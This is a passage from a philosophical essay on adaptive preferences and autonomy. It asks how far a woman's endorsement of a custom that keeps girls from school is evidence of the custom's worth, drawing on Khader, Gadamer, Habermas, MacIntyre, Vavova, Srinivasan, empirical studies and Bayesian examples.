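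Marina Oshana treats social conditions as part of autonomy itself. Suppose two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through exactly the same thoughts, but only one could leave if she changed her mind. Oshana would say that the woman who could leave is more autonomous.

Critics reply that such theories take authority away from people who already have little. *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2020), an article on the "epistemological weaknesses" of these theories, opposes the verdict that the women in question are not autonomous. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) argues that if autonomy partly consists in living under decent social conditions, oppressed people have less of it than their oppressors. They would then have a weaker claim to run their own lives, which is what dominant groups have often said about them.

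Khader adds a practical reason for caution, which is that people living under a custom are often the best judges of what they would lose from a reform. Some of the veiled women Narayan described depended on income from a shrine whose appeal depended on the women's visible purity. A reformer who treated their support for veiling as a symptom of oppression might have closed the shrine and left them poorer.

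Christman had also complained that theories of this kind impose an official idea of the good life. Stoljar, in *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*, answers that one can make autonomy depend on outside conditions without wanting the state to promote a particular way of living. Enoch similarly denied that a lack of autonomy is ever in itself a reason to interfere. This is a good answer about laws, but it does less to reassure Mara, because an official who thinks her opinion is not really hers has less reason to listen to her explain it.

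Stoljar's criterion, like Enoch's, requires a prior judgement about what is unjust, so we cannot use it to learn what Mara's reflection shows about the rule. The criterion helps the official only if he can decide that the rule is oppressive without consulting the women, and in that case he no longer needs their reflection as evidence.

### Gadamer and Habermas

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that no one reflects without relying on what she has inherited. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argued that all understanding starts from *prejudices*, meaning literally judgements made beforehand. *The traditional context of critique* (2016) observes that the word sounds worse in English than in German. Someone reading an old letter guesses from the first lines what it is about and corrects the guess as she reads on. If she refused to guess, she would have nothing to correct. In the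 same way, Mara can find out that one of her assumptions is false only while she relies on other assumptions.

Gadamer accused the Enlightenment of being prejudiced against prejudice itself. He also defended authority, arguing that real authority rests on recognising that someone else knows better, as a student may recognise that a good teacher does, and that accepting it can be reasonable.

Jürgen Habermas, the leading critical theorist of the next generation, replied to Gadamer in 1967. He agreed that reasoning always takes place within a tradition but, according to First Things' *Habermas on Gadamer*, objected that Gadamer did not properly distinguish people who reflect on their involvement in a tradition from people who are simply involved in it. Suppose a woman has always believed that her father knew best, and realises at thirty that she believed it because he hit her when she argued.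 She may still think he was usually right, but she can no longer believe it merely because he said so, and she will want other reasons.

Habermas held that traditions pass on relations of power along with insight, and that people may not be able to tell the two apart in ordinary conversation. He took psychoanalysis as a model. A patient keeps doing something she cannot explain, the analyst uses a theory to help her see the cause, and once she sees it she may be able to stop. Misgeld reports in *Modernity and Hermeneutics* that Habermas thought reflection could dispel the illusions of whole groups in a similar way, especially with the help of a general theory of how modern societies could become more rational.

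Gadamer answered that a patient goes to an analyst because she is suffering and accepts the analyst's authority. The social critic has no such authority over his neighbours. If he treats their disagreement as a symptom, he stops listening to their reasons, and they may fairly ask whether anyone has examined him in the same way. The official likewise has no such authority over Mara, who did not ask for his help. Gadamer also thought that confidence in reflection's power to free people was itself inherited from the Enlightenment.

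*The traditional context of critique* finds Gadamer and Habermas much closer than they are in the usual picture, described by Gall, in which Gadamer defends tradition and Habermas defends critique. Its author sympathises more with Habermas but sides with Gadamer overall, because people cannot ultimately reject tradition. *Between Enlightenment and Romanticism* (2014) also denies that Gadamer was simply against the Enlightenment, but it argues that the idea of tradition in *Truth and Method* falls short of his earlier account of reason as dialogue.

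Gadamer seems right about where criticism starts, but this does not refute Habermas, since people can use a tradition's own standards to expose force within it. Suppose Mara's religion teaches that a promise made under threat does not bind. If she learned that her great-grandmothers accepted the rule after men beat girls for going near a school, she could apply that teaching to the rule. She could do this without the official's ideas about equality, but she would need to know the history, which the families who did the beating may not have passed on.

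### MacIntyre on traditions in crisis

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre shared Gadamer's view that there is no reasoning outside traditions, but he explained how one tradition can still lose an argument to another. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he described what he called an *epistemological crisis*, in which a tradition stops making progress by its own standards. Its methods no longer solve the problems that its members think matter, and applying them more strictly only reveals new failures.

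For MacIntyre, a way out requires new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the tradition could not solve them before, and preserve some continuity with the beliefs its members had shared. Sometimes the members find such ideas themselves. At other times the ideas come from a rival tradition, and the members can then see, by their own standards, that it explains their failure better than their own tradition does. In MacIntyre's example, followers of late medieval physics had reason to accept the physics of Galileo and Newton, which solved problems about motion that theirs could not and explained where theirs had gone wrong.

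Something similar could happen in Mara's district. The women defend the rule because they think it produces dependable women. Suppose the men leave to work in distant cities and send money home with written instructions. Wives who cannot read take the letters to a shopkeeper, who cheats them. Mothers respond by training their daughters harder in everything their own mothers taught them, and the debts keep growing. Then a woman from a nearby town, who shares their religion, tells them that running a household always meant handling whatever the household depended on, and that theirs now depends on letters. Her explanation accounts for both the rule's past success and its present failure, and it keeps the ideal of the dependable woman. Mara could accept it without first coming to admire the town.

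People can avoid a crisis of this kind by blaming individuals. The neighbours said that the district's one educated girl was fit for nothing when she came home, and they could also call the indebted wives careless. A rule can also meet a standard that is itself the problem. If the district valued daughters only for their obedience, a rule that made them obedient would never fail. Susan Moller Okin made the related objection in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that men had built the traditions MacIntyre favoured while largely excluding women. Women in such traditions have had little say in what counts as a failure.

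### Revising a culture from inside

Watson remarks that a person can step back from some of her aims and principles only by relying on others that she keeps. If she stepped back from all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left. So she can't judge her culture from a neutral standpoint, but she can question any part of it. Mara might question the rule because she believes that a mother should prepare her daughters for widowhood, and years later she might question that belief on some other ground.

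The sceptical argument relies on the premise that people get their standards from the culture they judge. But this would determine their verdict in advance only if all those standards led to the same conclusion. Most cultures teach people to value several things that can conflict, such as obedience, honesty and the welfare of their children, and people can use one of these values to question another.

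How well they do this depends partly on skill. The philosopher Diana Meyers thinks oppressive upbringings can weaken introspection and imagination, and that education can strengthen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her account of programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another to imagine the grief of families whose daughters had died. A third began from a commitment the women already had, asking them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but had a different culture. The organisers could still steer the outcome by choosing whose lives the women imagined. In Mara's district, a fair programme would include educated women who regretted leaving as well as those who were glad they had.

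Mara may already have done some of this without a programme. Suppose she refused to let her elder daughter marry at fifteen, as girls in the district usually do, because two of her own sisters had died in childbirth. She evidently does not approve of everything she was brought up to accept. The official could then learn more from her approval of keeping girls at home than from the same opinion held by a neighbour who had never questioned a custom. But Mara saw the harm of early marriage when her sisters died, and the harm of keeping girls at home is harder for her to see, because she has never known what her sisters would have done with an education.

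## Whether the cultural origin of a judgement is a reason to doubt it

However well Mara reflects, she can see that she would probably think differently about schools if she had grown up in the official's city, and he would probably agree with her if he had grown up in the district. Mill made the same observation about religion in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that the causes that make a man a Churchman (a member of the Church of England) in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. According to Mill, it never troubles the man that "mere accident" decides which of these religions he trusts.

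The philosopher G. A. Cohen was troubled by the origin of one of his own beliefs. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) describes how he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the distinction between *analytic* sentences, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and *synthetic* ones, whose truth also depends on how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted this distinction, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it, though both groups knew the same arguments. In some sense, then, Cohen accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it is sound.

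Cohen had the same worry about his egalitarian politics. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, points out that if Cohen's argument works, it is irrational to keep many of the religious and other beliefs people learn as children. Boot thinks the argument is fallacious.

### The debunking argument

A *debunking argument* gives the way a belief came about as a reason to be less confident of it. Applied to Mara, it goes like this:

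1. Mara believes the rule is good for girls because she grew up in the district.
2. The fact that she grew up there has no bearing on whether the rule is good for girls.
3. Anyone who learns that she holds a belief because of something with no bearing on its truth should become less confident of it.
4. So when Mara learns why she holds her belief, she should become less confident of it.

If the first two premises are true, Mara's upbringing is what Vavova calls an *irrelevant influence*, something that affects a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same upbringing can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Growing up in the district is an excellent way to learn what running a household there involves, but it does not make the rule good.

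The first premise is often true, even of beliefs about things scientists can measure. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* describes psychological research suggesting that people's cultural background drives their views on politically contested questions such as global warming.

The third premise is too strong. Every belief owes something to irrelevant influences, so if the premise has no exceptions, everyone should be less confident of everything, including the premise itself. The person making the argument learned somewhere to distrust beliefs that come from upbringing, and where he learned it is irrelevant to whether he is right. This does not prove the premise false, since people can have reason to doubt something true. But the official cannot use the premise to single out Mara's belief, because it applies equally to his own belief that girls should study.

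Mill drew a narrower conclusion. He argued that whole ages can be wrong, just as individuals can, so people should not silence an opinion merely because everyone around them is sure it is false.

### When an origin is a reason for doubt

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not always discredit it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Growing up in the district likewise gave Mara some evidence, since she saw what happened to the girl who went away to study.

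Cohen's case is more worrying because both groups of students had the same evidence. According to Vavova, White thinks the reason for Cohen to worry is ordinary disagreement, since other intelligent people came to a different conclusion. Vavova replies that a belief's origin can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, the citizens' agreement should not reassure any of them. Similarly, Mara should not be much reassured by her neighbours' agreement if they all learned their opinion in the same way.

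Another reply, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that someone with good reasons for a belief can simply count herself lucky to have had an upbringing that led her to it. Vavova thinks this would let people ignore even the clearest signs of error. If you discovered that a hypnotist had made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, although the hypnotist's work is not evidence about Maine. (The capital is Augusta.)

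Vavova illustrates the difference with an imagined experiment. You watch a short video, then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that led them to misread the data. They cannot say which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pets obviously do help, so you must have been in the half that saw no cues. There is a 50% chance that you saw the misleading video, whereas the experimenters could also have seen such a video at some time but have no particular reason to think they did.

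Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rely on that belief or on the arguments and evidence for it. She rejects a stricter principle, on which people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could satisfy that principle for all their beliefs at once, because they have to rely on some of them to check the others.

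By Vavova's standard, Cohen probably should have been less confident. Leaving aside his view of the distinction, he thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well. At least one of them must have taught its students the wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had such a reason if he had known that W. V. Quine, Harvard's leading critic of the distinction, was a magnetic teacher and that A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore. Harvard students would then have been more likely than Oxford students to believe something just because their teacher did.

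Mara can likewise ask whether, leaving aside her opinion of the rule and her reasons for it, the district is a worse place than the city to find out what is good for girls. In one way it is, because people there have seen only one girl go away to study, while people in the city have known many women with and without schooling. That gives her a reason to be less confident that does not assume schooling is good. But the official has never seen an educated girl come home to neighbours who look down on her, so he too has an independent reason to doubt his opinion of what school would do for the girls of this district.

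Awkwardly, Vavova's principle implies that a more thorough upbringing can leave a person with less reason to doubt what it taught her. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic–synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to judge it by, so under her principle he need not revise anything. Similarly, a woman whose every standard depended on the rule would have less reason to doubt it than Mara, who has other standards to test it against. She might reasonably keep her belief, but the official would be wrong to treat her approval as better evidence than Mara's.

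What Mara should believe is therefore a different question from what the official can learn from her. Some philosophers think the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion, as when a jury divides over a difficult case. If so, Mara and the official may both be reasonable. Vavova points out that either might still have failed to meet their own standards, for instance through wishful thinking. Even if neither has, they cannot both be right about whether the rule is good for girls, so the official needs to know more than that Mara is reasonable.

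### A woman taught that she deserves to be beaten

In *Radical Externalism* (2020), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes a woman, Radha, who seems to have done everything that reflection requires. Radha lives in rural India with a husband who regularly beats her and tells her it is her own fault for being disobedient or uncaring. Her parents, elders and friends agree with him, and nobody she knows has ever suggested otherwise. She has thought about it thoroughly and concluded that wives who misbehave deserve to be beaten. Radha thinks her husband is right, whereas Vasanti, whom Nussbaum met, put up with her husband's violence but thought it was bad.

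Radha is sincere, and her belief fits everything people have told her. Srinivasan nevertheless thinks the belief is unjustified, because the ideology Radha grew up with has cut her off from the moral facts of her situation. She does not blame Radha. She thinks Radha has an excuse for her belief but not a justification, like a driver who backs carefully out of his drive and kills a neighbour's dog.

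Srinivasan uses the case in a dispute about what makes a belief justified. *Internalists* think this depends only on the believer's mind, such as whether the belief fits her evidence. *Externalists* think it also depends on how the belief is connected to the world, such as whether it was formed in a way that usually produces true beliefs. Internalists often ask us to imagine a brain in a vat that a computer supplies with an ordinary person's experiences. The brain falsely believes it has hands, but many people think this belief is justified, because everything seems to the brain exactly as it would to someone with hands. Srinivasan argues that Radha is in much the same position, yet her belief seems unjustified.

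Under externalism, a belief can also be justified even if the person who holds it cannot defend it. Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist towards Arabs but cannot say why. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues, as she reliably does. Srinivasan considers her belief justified. By the same reasoning, a girl in Mara's district might know that the rule was unfair without being able to explain why.

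Srinivasan answers the possible objection that people call Radha's belief unjustified only because it is so horrible. She imagines a man called Thomas, who grew up among people who all defend abortion but cannot shake the conviction that it is wrong. Srinivasan thinks abortion is permissible, but she says that if it were wrong, and Thomas had sensed this, his belief would be justified, so her verdicts do not simply follow her politics.

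Another of Srinivasan's examples supports her argument less well. A woman wrongly believes that she deserves the last slice of cake, because her friends and family say so and she agrees after careful reflection. Srinivasan suspects that internalists would be more willing to call this belief justified than Radha's, and she thinks this is because no oppressive ideology is involved. But the woman is as wrong as Radha and has as much support for her belief, so the difference might also be that her mistake does her no harm.

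In *Radical Internalism*, the internalist Johnson King (2020) objects to comparing Radha with a brain in a vat. The brain's experiences exactly match those of someone who really has hands, so it seems odd to say that only one of them is justified in believing they have hands. But nobody in exactly Radha's situation would deserve to be beaten, so there is no matching woman whose belief that she deserves it is true. Srinivasan answers that evidence can mislead people even about things that could not have been otherwise. An early chemist with an impure sample might get evidence that water is not H₂O, although water could not have been anything else. This seems right, so Johnson King needs another reason to reject Srinivasan's conclusion.

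She finds one in the effort Radha has made. In her view, justification comes in degrees, and people earn it partly by looking for ways their evidence might be incomplete or distorted. If Radha has tried hard to understand her situation and keeps reaching the same conclusion, her belief is "fairly well-justified". Johnson King says this gives Radha credit for doing her best without endorsing the ideology that misled her. She thinks calling the belief unjustified just because of that ideology disrespects Radha by treating her as if she had played no part in forming her opinions.

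Johnson King also warns against trusting a feeling merely because it is in fact reliable. In one example, Alice, a white woman, senses that her black colleague Liam speaks to her dismissively because she is a woman. He replies that people often think him aggressive because of a stereotype about black men, and reminds her of times when he went out of his way to be polite. Johnson King thinks Alice should consider his explanation even if she is right about him. The official should likewise be careful, because he may be good at noticing unfairness to women but still miss his own prejudice against country people.

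Other philosophers doubt that Radha's case settles the dispute. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that her belief seems unjustified but does not think this supports externalism, because externalism's critics only said that it gives the wrong answer in *some* cases. Pettigrew (2021), in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, thinks there may be several legitimate concepts of justification that serve different purposes. For example, an internalist concept might be better for deciding whom to blame.

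Pettigrew's suggestion fits the distinction between what Mara should believe and what the official can learn from her. Srinivasan and Johnson King disagree about how well Radha formed her belief, but they agree that the belief is false and that ideology misled her. Neither would treat her opinion as evidence that wives deserve to be beaten.

The official has a harder task than Srinivasan's readers, because Srinivasan tells them that Radha is wrong, but nobody can tell the official that Mara is. If he were an externalist, he would have to know whether the district usually teaches the truth about what is good for girls before he could say whether Mara's belief was justified. Johnson King similarly objects that externalist verdicts rely on information people do not have about themselves or each other. But the official can still ask how often women with Mara's upbringing would approve of good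 rules and how often they would approve of bad ones.

### What an endorsement is worth

One endorsement should barely change the official's mind if people endorse bad cultures almost as often as good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that he starts out thinking a culture is equally likely to serve its members well or badly. Suppose also that, among people who know only the culture they grew up in, 90% endorse it if it is good and 85% endorse it if it is bad. If he asked 100 such people from a good culture and 100 from a bad one, 175 would endorse their culture, and 90 of those would come from the good one. One endorsement therefore raises the probability that a culture is good from 50% to only about 51% (90/175).

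Now suppose he asks people who have lived under both kinds of culture, and they endorse the good one 80% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time. If he asks 100 people about each, 80 of the 110 endorsements would be of the good culture, so a single endorsement raises the probability that the endorsed culture is good to about 73%.

The same method works for objections. Among people who know only their own culture, 10 in 100 object to a good one and 15 in 100 to a bad one, so an objection lowers the probability that the culture is good to 10/25, or 40%. An objection from someone who has lived under both lowers it to 20/90, or about 22%.

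| Probability that the culture is good | After one endorsement | After one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Person who knows only this culture | 51% | 40% |
| Person who has lived under both | 73% | 22% |

As with the earlier figures for Mara's district, the official learns more from an objection than from an endorsement. An objection from someone who knows only her own culture changes the probability that the culture is good about seven times as much as her endorsement would, because endorsements are seven times as common. But even after she objects, there is still a 40% chance that the culture is good.

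The result also depends on the probability the official starts with. Pettigrew gives an example in which police compare DNA from a murder scene with samples from all 100,000 people in a town, using a test that is wrong 1% of the time, and put the first person who matches on trial. About 1,000 innocent people would also match, so the probability that this person is guilty is only about 1 in 1,000, though a juror might think it is 99%. Likewise, if the official had good independent reasons to think a culture had a 10% chance of being good, an endorsement from someone who had lived under both cultures would raise that only to about 23%.

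Asking more people helps if they form their opinions independently. Twenty independent endorsements from people who knew only their own culture would raise the probability from 50% to about 76%, slightly more than a single endorsement from someone who had lived under both. If all twenty were repeating what the same grandmother had taught them, they would count as one endorsement and raise it only to 51%.

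When people's judgements share a cause, their agreement can even be evidence against what they endorse. Suppose a culture is equally likely to be good or bad, and each woman in a good culture makes up her own mind, with a 90% chance of endorsing it. Four in five bad cultures teach their members so thoroughly that every woman endorses them, while in the rest each woman has only a 25% chance of doing so. Women in bad cultures then endorse them 85% of the time on average, so after one endorsement the probability that the culture is good is still 51%. But twenty women would all endorse a good culture only about 12% of the time, compared with 80% for a bad one, so if all twenty endorse their culture, the probability that it is good falls to about 13%. Unanimity counts against the culture here only because the example assumes that bad cultures teach more thoroughly than good ones.

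Objections can share a cause too. If five women in the district began to object to the rule after hearing the same visiting preacher, the official should not count them as five independent critics.

### What survives of the sceptical argument

One premise of the sceptical argument about Mara was that if people would approve of a thing whether or not it is good, their approval does not show that it is good. This is true if they are equally likely to approve in either case. The debunking argument suggests a much stronger premise, that approval shows nothing if it comes from a person's upbringing. The earlier example of medical training and hand-washing shows that this stronger premise is false.

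A weaker premise still holds, which is that people's approval is evidence that something is good only to the extent that they would be less likely to approve if it were bad. This doesn't settle how strong the evidence from Mara's approval is. To find out, the official would need to know how often women with her upbringing approve of harmful rules, and he cannot learn that from one rule whose effects are in dispute. He could look for indirect signs, such as whether the women who fare worst under a custom also approve of it least. The large surveys of what disadvantaged people think of their society broadly showed this pattern.

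If he decided that Mara would have approved whether or not the rule harms girls, he should ignore her approval. But he should not count it against the rule, because it would give him no new reason to think the rule harms girls.

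## Tests for an endorsement that deserves trust

Mara's approval would be better evidence about the rule if she had been in a position to find the rule bad and say so. Philosophers, economists and political theorists have proposed several conditions that might put people in that position: knowing another way of life, gaining new options, being free to leave, learning where their opinions came from, having all the relevant facts, or having lived with the results. The official could test an endorsement against any of these conditions, but people can meet them all and still approve of something that harms them.

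### Knowing both lives

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. People often apply his rule to whole ways of life, not just pleasures. Nussbaum relied on a similar rule when she pointed out that women who had learned to read would not go back to being illiterate.

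Colonial America provided an unusual trial of the rule. In a 1753 letter, Benjamin Franklin wrote that once Native American children raised by colonists had visited their relatives, nobody could persuade them to return to the colonists. He also wrote that colonists whom Native Americans had captured when young soon tired of colonial life after their friends ransomed them, and escaped back to their captors.

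The ransomed captives were not glad to be home, and the children whom colonists had raised did not stay with them. Always preferring the life they knew first would explain only the children's choice, while always preferring the most recent one would explain only the captives'. So the difference probably has something to do with the two ways of life. Mill's rule is useful because it can expose approval that comes only from familiarity, as long as people have moved in both directions. The official would learn something if women who left the district for the city preferred the city, but he would learn much more if women who had moved the other way wished they were back in the city.

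Franklin's evidence is anecdotal. Many captives went home gladly, and the Native American children may have been escaping the colonists' prejudice rather than their way of life.

The rule also assumes that someone who has lived two lives can still judge both. Eunice Williams was seven when raiders took her from Deerfield, Massachusetts, in 1704. A Mohawk family near Montreal adopted her, and within a few years she had forgotten English. She married a Mohawk man and refused her father's pleas to come home. By the time she chose between the two lives, she probably remembered little of the first and judged it by the standards of the second.

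The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and changes what she cares about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have already done it say they love it and would never go back. But they are vampires now, so they can only tell you that the life suits vampires. If schooling is transformative in this sense, an educated woman's love of her life is good evidence that the life suits educated women, but weaker evidence that Mara would have been better off becoming one.

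Mill knew that some people who had enjoyed the higher pleasures later gave them up for lower ones. He explained that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, a capacity he compared to a tender plant that dies easily. That may often be true, but anyone can use the same explanation to dismiss people who have tried both options and prefer the other one. The women of the district could say that the city's women have lost the capacity to enjoy running a household.

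### New alternatives

Another test is whether people still approve after they get new alternatives. If Mara approves of the rule only because she sees no other way for a girl to live, her approval should weaken once she sees one.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied something close to this as cable television spread through rural India. Popular serials showed city women who were better educated than the viewers, married later and often worked outside the home. Over three years, interviewers repeatedly surveyed 2,700 households in 180 villages in four states and Delhi. Cable reached 21 of the villages for the first time in the second or third year. Jensen and Oster compared the change in each woman's answers when cable arrived with the change over the same period in villages where cable access had not changed. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between villages,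 such as a better location.

After cable television arrived, women thought fewer situations justified a husband in beating his wife, and they were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions, and fewer were pregnant. In an earlier version of the study, Jensen and Oster wrote that some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

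Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the same data but found some of them fragile. Six questions measured attitudes to beating, and answers to three of them did not change. The largest change was on a question about a wife who takes household money for herself, which the original study had described as being about a wife whose family fails to provide expected jewellery. Without that question, the effect on attitudes was smaller and only marginally significant. Cable had no effect on whether women said beating was never acceptable. It also had no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the survey.

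The economist Berk Özler had criticised an earlier report on the replication in *How scientific are scientific replications?*, on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. He quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of constructing the measure of attitudes to beating made the result statistically insignificant. He also counted 54 tests in one part of the replication, enough for a few to look interesting by chance. On balance, cable seems to have changed some women's attitudes, though perhaps not by much, and perhaps only among women with some schooling.

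It is harder to tell whether television revealed what these women already wanted or gave them new wants. They may always have hated the beatings but assumed, as Vasanti once did, that wives had to put up with them. Or they may have copied characters they admired, in which case different characters would have led them to different opinions. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2014), in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, point out that many Indian soap operas promote conservative values, so the women were not simply watching lessons in equality. Some women may also have learned which answers sound modern. The fall in pregnancies suggests that this is not the full explanation, because the women's lives changed as well as their answers.

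Television may have changed what women thought about beating, or mainly what they were willing to say about it. A list experiment before cable arrived could have helped settle this by testing whether women already rejected beating in private.

Learning about other ways to live can reveal that people approved of their own culture only because they knew of no alternative. But approval that persists isn't necessarily trustworthy, because people may not see the alternatives as open to them. A woman who cannot read may watch a serial about a lawyer in Mumbai without thinking that she could live like that, so her opinions might stay the same. This is one possible explanation of why cable had no effect on women without education.

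A new option can also make an old one worse. If half the girls in Mara's district went to school, families might start to want educated brides, and a girl who stayed at home would do worse than her mother had. If Mara then turned against the rule, she would be judging life at home after it had become worse, so her change of mind would not show that her earlier approval had been mistaken.

### Freedom to leave

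The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has argued that a community may live by its own customs, even illiberal ones, as long as its members are free to leave. His argument is about the community's authority, but people often also treat a decision to stay as evidence that the community is good for its members.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, seem to meet this condition unusually well. They baptise only people who are old enough to choose, usually between about 18 and 22. From about 16, young people have a period called *rumspringa*, or "running around", when they are not yet bound by a baptismal vow. Some of them drink, buy phones or drive cars. Anyone who then decides against baptism has broken no vow, so the church does not shun them.

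About 85% or more of young Amish people end up joining the church. Charles Hurst and David McConnell studied the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, for *An Amish Paradox* (2010) and found that the proportion ranged from about 60% in the relatively relaxed New Order churches to more than 95% in one of the stricter groups.

If the Amish kept their children only by force, most of those children would presumably leave once they could. The high retention rate therefore counts against the idea that nobody would choose this life, but how much more it shows depends on what leaving involves.

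Amish children usually finish school after the eighth grade, at about 14. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to keep them out of high school. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the court had considered the parents' wishes but not the children's. A child, he wrote, might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. A boy who leaves at 18 can find work on a building site, but he would need years of study to become an engineer. When he decides whether to stay, he is therefore comparing Amish life with the outside life open to someone whose schooling prepared him to be Amish.

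He does not see much of that outside life during Rumspringa, either. Most young people still live with their parents and spend their free time with other Amish youths. Someone who gets tired of parties may think he is tired of the outside world.

People who leave also lose much of their family life, because they no longer share the work, worship and visits that fill their relatives' weeks. Those who leave after baptism are also shunned, in many churches until they repent. In an invented example, 55 of 100 young people prefer Amish life, 30 prefer life outside but not by enough to make up for losing their families, and 15 prefer it strongly enough to leave. The church keeps 85 of the 100, although only 55 prefer its way of life.

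The Amish could fairly reply that closeness to family is part of what makes their life good. But people also lose their families when they leave bad communities, so the fear of losing them is weak evidence of whether this community is good. The same doubt applies to the Ohio churches, where the strictest keep the most young people. They may do so because they offer the best life, or because their young people would find the outside world the most foreign.

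The official can learn more from people who leave than from people who stay, just as objections are more informative than approvals. Someone who gives up her family to get away must have had a strong reason, or believed she did. Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that freedom to leave is worth least to girls, because the communities they might want to leave often educate them less than boys and marry them off young. At sixteen, Mara could have walked to the city, but she would not have been able to read the street signs there.

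### Learning where the approval came from

Bernard Williams holds that people's acceptance of a political power does not count if that power produced it. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey applies this principle by asking whether people would still accept their rulers if the rulers had no force to use against them. A passage that Aytac quotes from Williams suggests a more practical test. Williams says that someone who discovers that she accepts a moral claim solely because of somebody's power "will have no reason to go on accepting it". The official could therefore tell people how they came by an opinion and then ask whether they still hold it.

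China introduced new high school politics textbooks at different times in different provinces between 2004 and 2010. Davide Cantoni and colleagues, in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), compared Peking University students who had used the new textbooks with those who had used the old ones. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more and thought of China as more democratic, as the government had intended. Williams's principle would therefore discount part of this trust.

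Suppose one of these students learns about the study. If she trusted officials only because of her lessons, she no longer has a reason to. But if an honest official once helped her father get his pension, she still has some reason to trust them, and her opinion is better evidence than it was before.

People often keep a belief after learning that power helped produce it. Norwegians learn at school that kings imposed Christianity on the country by force about a thousand years ago, and many Norwegians are still Christians. Their continued belief is not circular, because those kings no longer have power over them and nobody is using modern belief to show that the kings had a right to rule.

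A person's remaining reasons are more worrying if they come from the same source. The student might say she trusts officials because the country has grown rich, but the same textbooks taught her that officials deserve the credit. She would pass Williams's test because power is not her *sole* reason. As with Christman's test of alienation, the people most influenced by their teachers may find it easiest to pass.

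Suppose 100 women in Mara's district approved of the rule, and the official explained to them who had taught it to them and who gained from it. If all 100 still approved, he would not know whether the rule was good or the teaching had been thorough. If 40 changed their minds, and most of those 40 had fared badly under the rule, he could take the approval of the other 60 more seriously.

Aytac thinks the test also fails people who should pass. Some people support a state because its power over others is part of their identity, such as a citizen who is proud of his empire's conquests. The state's power has produced his support, so he fails the test, but Aytac argues that the state has not dominated *him*. This is a problem if the test is meant to detect domination, but less of one if it is meant to detect poor evidence, because his pride in the conquests is weak evidence of whether the state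 governs him well.

### What a fully informed self would want

People might be better judges of their lives if they knew everything relevant. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want for her actual self if she had complete information, a vivid imagination and no faults in her reasoning. Harsanyi's "true" preferences, which Nussbaum criticised, are similar. Khader's condition that a person might change her preference after examining it critically is related but much less demanding.

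Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk because it is a familiar comfort. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The test works well for factual mistakes like this one.

Asking what a fully informed person would choose works less well for choices between whole lives. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could have full information about all the lives open to her. To know what a life would be like, a person has to appreciate it as she would if she were living it, and that may require a particular character. A fully informed Mara would have to know how it feels to be a woman who finds everything she wants in her household, and how it feels to be a surgeon who would find that life unbearable. She could not have both outlooks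 at once. If she had them one after the other, the second would affect how she remembered the first.

Even if someone could take in both, Rosati doubts that this person's preferences would have authority over the original Mara. The experience might have changed her so much that Mara would have no reason to accept her advice about how to live.

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, identifies a problem that remains even if everyone is ideally informed and rational. He imagines a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values. Each score below shows how good a life is by a given set of values, from 0 for the worst possibility to 1 for the best:

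| | Struggling artist with an artist's values | Successful banker with a banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by an artist's values | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Judged by a banker's values | – | 1 |

The man would rather remain a poor artist than become a rich banker who no longer cares about art. But if he did become a banker, he would think he had the best life possible. The change is a gain, from 0.8 to 1, if we judge each life by the values he would hold while living it, but a loss, from 0.8 to 0.3, if we judge both lives by his present values.

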